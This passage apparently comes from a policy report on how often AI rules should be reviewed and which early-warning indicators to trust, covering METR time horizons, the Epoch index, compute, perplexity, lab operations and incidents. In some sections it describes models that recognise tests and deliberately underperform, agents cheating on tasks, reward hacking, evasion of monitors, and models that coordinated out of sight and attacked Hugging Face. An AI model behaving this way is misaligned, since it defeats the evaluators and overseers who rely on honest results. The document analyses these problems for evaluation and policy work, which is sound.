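The five programmes that qualified covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence worked somewhat separately from those who decided whether to change the rules. Outsiders had generally imposed this arrangement on the agencies, which tended to dislike it. The reviews also depended on funding. Scientists used to update the recommended human intake of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995 they could do so only when they found sponsors.

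Aircraft safety differs from the other cases because events, rather than dates, prompt reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and also studies near misses. Across all forms of transport, it had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them. The planning consists of training and paying investigators before a crash happens. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a conference that Oye and Petersen later helped to organise on extending planned adaptation to driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

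The air pollution programme is the best test of a fixed schedule. In 1977 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national limits for major air pollutants every five years. The agency's researchers summarise the science on a pollutant, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to recommend a new limit.

These reviews have led the EPA to change what it measures, which a trigger probably could not have done. The original limit on particles in the air was aimed at visible black smoke. Studies later showed that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness, so the EPA switched to measuring particles below 10 micrometres across, and then added a limit for those below 2.5. A trigger based on the smoke measurement would have relied on the wrong measure. McCray and colleagues suspect that the EPA would have been slower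 without scheduled reviews, though nobody can be sure. The stakes were high, since figures they cite imply that particle limits account for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation.

The schedule also helped to produce the evidence. Congress funded a ten-year research programme on particles to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that once officials present a decision as permanent, scientists and their funders have little reason to study it further, whereas a future review keeps the question open. This may be the most valuable thing about a fixed date for the evidence dilemma, because a government that announces what it will want to know in two years' time gives people a reason to research it.

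The EPA's record on deadlines is much less impressive. It began several reviews only after opponents took it to court, and the Center for Biological Diversity (2022) and other environmental groups were still suing over missed deadlines decades later. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a free-market think tank critical of the agency, and its count covers many duties besides these reviews, but there is little doubt that the EPA often misses its deadlines.

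By April 2026 the EPA's reviews of ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide were all overdue, according to *NAAQS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. The EPA had last reviewed carbon monoxide in 2011. Citizens can sue to force an overdue review, but nobody was doing so, because environmental groups expected the Trump administration to reach conclusions they would dislike. A fixed review date is hard to evade only when someone both wants the review and has the power to demand it.

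McCray and colleagues offer the partial defence that five years may be shorter than the science of air pollution requires. That excuse would not work for AI. The formula uses the interval that actually occurs, whatever the law prescribes. If a yearly AI review is six months late, the effect is the same as taking six months to act, and the growth rises from 11-fold to 37-fold.

### A date as the longest permitted gap

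Congress allowed the EPA to revise its limits "earlier or more frequently" than every five years, and the agency recently did so for fine particles. In 2020 it completed a scheduled review and kept the main annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. A year later, under a new president, it identified studies that supported a stricter limit. It wrote a supplement to its existing scientific assessment instead of starting again, and in 2024 it lowered the limit to 9.

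Industry groups and several states went to court, and after another change of president the EPA joined them in arguing that its own rule was unlawful. They argued that an early revision requires the same thorough review as a scheduled one. On 26 June 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously disagreed. According to Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the court reasoned that a full review every time would prevent the agency "from responding promptly to changes in the relevant science". The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

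An easier early review can also help people who want weaker rules. The law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the ruling affects what the present EPA can do, since the agency had wanted to reconsider the limit and can now do so without a thorough review. This seems fair, because an AI threshold can turn out to be too strict, and a developer with good evidence of this should not have to wait until next January.

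The air-quality law allows early revision but never requires it. President Carter's 1978 order had a similar weakness. It required agencies to review their rules periodically, especially when "technology, economic conditions or other factors have changed", but set no firm date and no measurable signal, so an agency could comply for years while doing very little.

A better arrangement for AI would use the fixed schedule to set the longest gap allowed between reviews, and add triggers that require an earlier one. Suppose officials must hold a review every year, or as soon as the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled since the last review. At the recent pace, the trigger would bring the review forward to day 105. If officials then took six months to act, task length would have grown 6.7-fold since the last review, instead of 37-fold. Nobody has to predict the doubling time,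 because faster progress brings the review sooner.

The fixed date protects against the trigger's failures. If progress slowed so much that a doubling took two years, the trigger would not fire that year, but the review would still take place, after 1.4-fold growth. If the test stopped working, or developers stopped sharing their results, officials would again face 37-fold growth between reviews. That is bad, but without a fixed date there would be no limit on how much growth could occur before the next review.

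Policymakers also need to decide whether an early review delays the next scheduled one. Under the appeals court's reading of the Clean Air Act, the EPA can hold a narrow early review of one pollutant, but this does not replace the thorough review due every five years. AI policymakers would be wise to adopt the same rule, because otherwise they could respond to one trigger after another without ever checking whether they were measuring the right thing.

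## Capability tests as early-warning indicators

A good early-warning indicator has to change long enough before the harm occurs to leave time to act. A rise in the indicator must also usually mean a rise in the danger. Testers must be able to measure it often, because a measurement that takes a year to produce is no better than a yearly review. It should also be hard to game, since a company whose release plans depend on a number has a reason to influence it.

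Few measurements meet all of these requirements. A count of AI-assisted cyberattacks tracks the harm closely, but only after the attacks have happened. Anyone can give a model a multiple-choice biology exam in an afternoon, but a high score is weak evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon. Capability evaluations fall between these two, and two ways of summarising them are now the usual measures of AI progress.

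### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, the source of the doubling times of 131 and 89 days, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed it because models were reaching the top of individual benchmarks faster and faster, and no single benchmark suited both a weak model and a strong one.

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. Tasks in the original set take people from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. If it has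 no reliable timing for a task, METR uses an expert's estimate.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model with tools and a program that lets it work in steps, and each one gets six tries at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve of the agent's success against the logarithm of task length, which amounts to:

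probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% is a success rate across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

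Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, collected the values that made the measure famous:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These models are all now out of date. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the top of the scale at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. In November METR tested models on a new set of longer tasks and found that growth on work a computer can check was still exponential.

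The time horizon gives fairly timely warning, because a model probably has to manage long tasks before it can run a long cyberattack or a research project by itself. It is also reasonably hard to game, because METR keeps some tasks private and tunes each agent on separate practice tasks so that the final score reflects the model's best work. This matters because a developer wants high scores for its advertising but may want low ones if a high score would trigger costly safeguards. The easiest way to get a low score is to give the model poor tools or too little computing time.

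METR's testing does less well on frequency. One evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't test every important model. After its May update, METR still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Critics mostly doubt that METR's time horizon tracks anything important. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample. Few of the tasks involve a scarce resource, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR acknowledges these differences from real work, and adds that its human testers probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. But if every human time were twice too long, the horizon would halve and its doubling time would stay the same. Such errors distort the trend only if the percentage error changes with task length.

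Naam's objection about real work is more serious because it concerns the trend itself. On tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the length that models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend in METR's chart. METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels, so its chart can't show how close a particular danger is.

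### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds it with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. An old model and a new one don't need to have taken the same test, as long as shared benchmarks connect them through models in between. If a 2024 model took an easy benchmark alongside older models and a hard one alongside newer models, its two scores show how the difficulties compare.

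The units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% better than one that scores 130. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and every other score follows from those two.

In an analysis of scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It dated the change to April 2024 and estimated the acceleration at 90%. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The two indicators share some test data, so they aren't fully independent, but their agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration comes from a quirk of one test.

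Progress since then has been faster still. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, The Epoch Brief. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, so the 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, and the next 24 took 15. When METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, it used the company's in-house version of the index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

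Because the ECI mixes so many skills, it is a poor guide to any one danger. A model could gain two points by getting better at mathematics or at writing malicious code, and only the second would worry a cybersecurity official. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

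The index is better suited to helping officials decide when to look more closely. A jump in general capability is a reason to rerun the expensive tests for particular dangers.

### When a test reaches the end of its scale

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if some tasks are too hard for the model. Once the model succeeds at nearly every task, the fitted curve stays above 50% across the range of tasks, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve to longer ones. Testers call this saturation.

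This had begun to happen by February 2026. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 105 days. Officials who had promised a review at the next doubling could not have known whether that doubling had happened.

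In January, METR tried to keep its tests ahead of the models by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubling the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. With the new suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196. A law that relied on the doubling time would therefore have to allow for changes in the tests as well as in the models.

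The larger suite was adequate for little more than three months. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A reading of 16 hours was therefore effectively a minimum, and a much stronger model might have scored nearly the same.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. Suppose testers want 40 new tasks that each take a person 40 hours, and have three people do each task to time it. That is 4,800 hours of skilled work, or $720,000 at $150 an hour, excluding the cost of designing the tasks and of failed attempts. The work also takes months, during which the models improve.

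In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues extended the suite anyway. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But staff have to judge open-ended work by hand, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on it to remain hard to establish.

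METR has also tried measures with no maximum score. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR very roughly estimated that each further 1% cost $2,500. Six AI models then had up to $10,000 per run to beat the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This test should stay useful for longer because a speed record can always fall a little further, but it covers only one narrow kind of research.

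Tests can also measure how much a model helps people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave researchers eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model, and randomly assigned each of them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to what people worried about automated research want to know, but the study was a pilot on a single task, and it compared the two models with each other rather than with unaided work.

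These newer tests are probably better at tracking the harm, but they take longer and depend more on judgement. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and used five difficult tasks, including a version of the speedrun. It aimed to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, not whether the company had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A judgement like this may well be sounder than a score, but it is harder to write into a rule.

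### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Saturation does the most damage to tests used to rule out a danger. In these tests, testers look for a task that is easier than the dangerous act but that the model still can't do. For example, a model that can't find a flaw in a small program is very unlikely to be able to hack into a bank. Such tests are cheap and quick, and for several years they were enough to show that new models lacked the most dangerous capabilities.

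A capability test can rule a danger in by showing that a model can do the dangerous thing, or something very close to it, such as taking over a realistic copy of a company's network. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, a cleverer prompt or more computing time.

A capability test can rule out a danger only if its task is easier than the dangerous one, so that a model that fails the test is unlikely to manage the dangerous task. As models approach the dangerous level, fewer of these easier tasks remain that they can't do. Harder tests help for a while, but eventually any task the model fails will be as hard as the dangerous one, and failing it will no longer show a safety margin. If a model does become dangerous, no valid test can rule the danger out.

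A model may pass every cheap capability test even though nobody has shown that it can cause serious harm. Someone who wants proof of safety will treat this as a warning, while someone who wants proof of danger will see no reason to act. The evidence dilemma that the tests were supposed to ease then returns, so a rule has to state in advance which kind of proof it requires.

### Models that recognise a test

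A reassuring result is even weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested, as some can. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has observed models deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that detects a test may still perform as well as it can, but testers can't always tell whether a model with a poor score couldn't do the task or deliberately did badly.

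Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and a test would reveal it 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hold back half the time. The test would then miss the capability in 55% of cases, and a clean result would lower the chance only from 20% to about 12%.

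In this example, an alarming result is still valid, because a model that completes a dangerous task can do it whether or not it recognized the test. Recognizing the test therefore weakens tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability much more than tests meant to show that one exists. It is a particular problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a model cheats or obeys instructions, because a model that suspects a test only has to behave well for a while.

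### How late the warning may be

Even a ruling-in test without this problem can detect a danger late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay mathematically. They assume that testers can put every danger on one scale, from mild to severe, and arrange their tests along it. The tests at each level have a sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect a danger that is there. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected a danger. They also assume that no test detects a danger that isn't there, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

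Let *y** be the threshold that worries officials and *y* the true level of danger, which has already passed it. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing is:

*e*^(−*k*(*y* − *y**))

A capability test can reveal that a model has crossed a threshold only if the test's difficulty lies between the threshold and the model's true capability level. An easier test can't reveal the crossing, however well designed it is, because a model below the threshold could also pass. A test above the model's true level can't reveal it either, because the model will fail.

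Bova and colleagues use this to work out two measures of failure. One is bias, the average gap between the estimated danger and the real one. With constant sensitivity the gap settles at 1/*k*, so doubling the sensitivity halves it. The other is the delay before anyone notices that the danger has crossed the threshold. In their illustration the scale runs to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the danger rises by one level in each period:

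| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout (*k* = 2) | Almost none | 0.5 periods |
| Low throughout (*k* = 0.5) | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| High up to level 6, then almost none | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Low up to level 6, then almost none | About 40% | 1.3 periods |

Mediocre tests do surprisingly well as long as they continue far enough past the threshold. If they stop soon after it, the chance of missing the crossing rises from under 10% to about 40%. If officials set the threshold beyond the point where good testing ends, that chance rises above 80%. If each level took one doubling time of 105 days, a delay of 1.5 periods would be about five months, and officials would still need time to act after that.

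Testers with a limited budget have to choose which levels of danger to test for. If they concentrate on levels just above the present estimate, their errors build up, because each new round of tests starts from an estimate that was already too low. But if they spend everything on a distant threshold, they won't see the danger approaching and may conclude that there is no hurry. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also find that starting late is a serious disadvantage, because testers then have less time and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

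Competition can make this worse. In one simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut back as the race speeds up. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for some time, so the danger looks well understood. Then the models become too capable for those tests to measure, and the estimate's bias rises sharply just past the threshold.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not calculate the sensitivity of any real set of tests. Real dangers don't fit on a single scale, and tests sometimes raise false alarms. Their formula also treats each test as an independent chance to catch the danger. If there is a 10% chance that a model recognises the whole suite and deliberately underperforms, the chance of missing the danger can't fall below 10%, however many similar tests the developer buys. In that case, extra money would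 be better spent on a different kind of evidence.

The main lesson for budgets probably holds despite these objections. When measured danger levels off, either the models have stopped becoming more dangerous or the tests can no longer detect the increase, and the results may look the same in both cases. Bova and colleagues suggest that testers write down beforehand what results they would expect from a new test if the current estimate is right, and what they would expect if it is too low. This takes very little effort and makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

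## Warning signs from computing power, company operations, incidents and forecasts

Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Other indicators avoid these problems. A developer can calculate the computing power for a training run before the model exists, and its internal records show how much of its research is done by AI. Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong, and forecasts cover events nobody can measure yet.

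### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models there is a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it knows the operation count months before anyone can test the finished model.

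Outsiders can roughly estimate the computing power used to train a model from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If a third of that capacity did useful work, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Few companies can afford a training run of this size, and tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide. Several laws therefore use training compute to decide which developers they cover.

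Compute worked as a warning sign because larger training runs reliably produced more capable models, but that link has weakened. Epoch AI estimates, as Transformer reports, that GPT-5 used less computing power than its predecessor in pretraining, the main stage of learning from text. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. This total includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the figures are low because Anthropic needed less computing power than outsiders had assumed, not because they leave out part of the training.

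If developers become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* in *t* years. If *g* is three, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026. A law that kept a threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore exempt much more capable models in 2026 than in 2023.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point on the day of Kaplan's statement. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the July incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which it thinks may affect its own models more than most rivals'. The lower threshold would help for a while, but a tenfold cut makes up for only about two years of progress if efficiency triples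 every year, or about 15 months if it grows sixfold every year, so any threshold based on compute needs a date for revising it.

Some proposed international agreements would monitor only the largest computing clusters, backslashN points out, on the assumption that smaller ones can't produce anything dangerous for some time. Anthropic's figures make that assumption look weaker. Compute is still a cheap way to decide who should run expensive tests, since a very large training run warrants a close look, but a small one is no longer very reassuring.

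### Perplexity, and a proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking how well a model has learned rather than how much computation it used. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text that its developer kept out of the training data. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the measure looks only at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

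log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, and a lower value is better. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is 1.04. Its perplexity is *e*^1.04, or about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

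Companies seldom publish these figures. Pachocki gave OpenAI's results on its own internal code, and the table converts them into the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms):

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could usefully reason in steps |
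| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The improvements in perplexity look tiny compared with the changes in what the models could do. Pachocki watches perplexity for this reason, but the mismatch also makes it hard to interpret. He admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before it has a product, so the warning comes early but doesn't identify the danger.

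Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to pass the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI system reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The developers would then agree on another limit and milestone. As Business Standard pointed out, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, so the proposed trigger still lacks a threshold. It is also unclear whether rivals would slow down together.

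He concedes four weaknesses. One is that companies can't easily compare their results, because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the models' log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. This gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though neither model is better.

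Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's method of splitting text, and got 0.819. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who called this a special case and suggested that companies may need to measure loss per byte of text. Then it wouldn't matter that companies split text differently, but they would still have to agree on what text to use.

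Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, but he argues that improvements in it produce new abilities. Nearly everything about AI improves over time, so thezvi questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from lower perplexity. Even if perplexity and abilities improve together for years, perplexity may not be a safe guide to abilities.

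Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. This seems to be the most damaging of the four weaknesses, and Kaplan's reply concentrates on it. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
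| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. This can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted, so the cap could make models harder to control.

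The last weakness is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value on OpenAI's data is 0.6, but only 13% if it is 0.3. A company's progress could therefore look slow just as its models were improving most.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines about their exchange suggest. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and wants to work on shared measures. But Kaplan would give more weight to what finished models can do, including whether they can evade monitoring. Those capabilities seem a better basis for a limit. Perplexity is more useful as a reason to prepare capability tests before a model is finished.

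### What happens inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures of the company's operations: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Records like these cover models outsiders can't test, so they can reveal a change before it reaches the public.

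For the first measure, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but had not reached AL5 in any area.

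A yearly review held in February would have found almost nothing, and the next would have been a year away. But nobody can extend the trend very far, because fewer than two more doublings would take the share past 100%, and the work that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

Officials also can't work out how much research has sped up just from the share of work that AI leads. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to save a lot of time on the work it shares with people, or change how the company does research.

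The second measure covers the roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Another system examines records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human.

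It is hard to judge safety from these numbers. If every blocked action deserved blocking, more than 2,000 bad actions got through at a 90% catch rate, and at least 21,000 at a 50% catch rate. The published rate would be the same in both cases, and it would fall if the monitor got worse. To find the actual catch rate, someone has to plant bad actions and count how many the monitor misses. The small number of cases that reach people is also worth watching, because agents can multiply much faster than staff.

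For the third measure, Anthropic found that safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development during one week in July, and about 12% where AI was driving the research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company considers these estimates conservative and says some safety research depends more on people than on computers. One week is a small sample, and a company could raise the figure by changing what it counts as safety.

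In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that holds up even when companies relabel their work in this way. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. This is sensible if a limit depends on the figure, but some useful safety work would also count against a company, which might then do less of it.

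Anthropic has no standard method to follow, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Still, the new index improves on some of the company's earlier evidence. In February 2026, most of its autonomy tests were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had therefore based its judgement of the model's research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

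Independent checking is the obvious remedy, but companies still decide how much outsiders may publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that cutting details from METR's autumn study of Anthropic made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to develop AI faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing evidence of an acceleration can add to it.

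Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations a permanent place inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This could make its numbers much more trustworthy, but it would not give policymakers the same numbers from other companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". An indicator is a weak basis for a trigger if a company can stop publishing it when the news is bad.

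### Incidents

An incident report describes something that went wrong, or nearly did, in a real system, so it doesn't depend on a laboratory task being realistic. It is the best answer to the complaint that AI risks are speculative. It can also reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to test for.

The public AI Incident Database collects cases, largely from news stories, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the database in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Far more people were using AI, and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became. If reporters went from covering one incident in 20 to one in ten, the count would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

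Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and it can also give a rough estimate of how many AI incidents go unrecorded. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The first database then includes 20% of the incidents in the second. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, its 200 imply a total of about 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on the news, and a story prominent enough for one is likely to appear in the other. The method also can't count incidents that no one noticed. For example, people who lose money to a fraudulent email seldom know whether AI wrote it.

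Companies can miss incidents too. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch this, and the company found out only after its models had attacked Hugging Face. A legal deadline for reporting incidents usually helps only once the company knows about an incident.

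Incidents come late by definition, but a small one can be an early warning of a large one. This works best for harms that vary widely in severity, such as fraud and cyberattacks, where people can learn from many minor cases before a serious one. Near misses are especially valuable because people can learn from them before any harm is done. The actions that Anthropic's monitor blocks could serve this purpose if the company described them in enough detail. Incidents are a much poorer guide to biological weapons, because people who try to make one and fail have strong reasons to keep quiet. The first case that officials hear about could therefore be an epidemic.

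### Forecasts

For a danger like that, policymakers may have little evidence beyond expert judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They estimated the yearly risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, deliberately or by accident.

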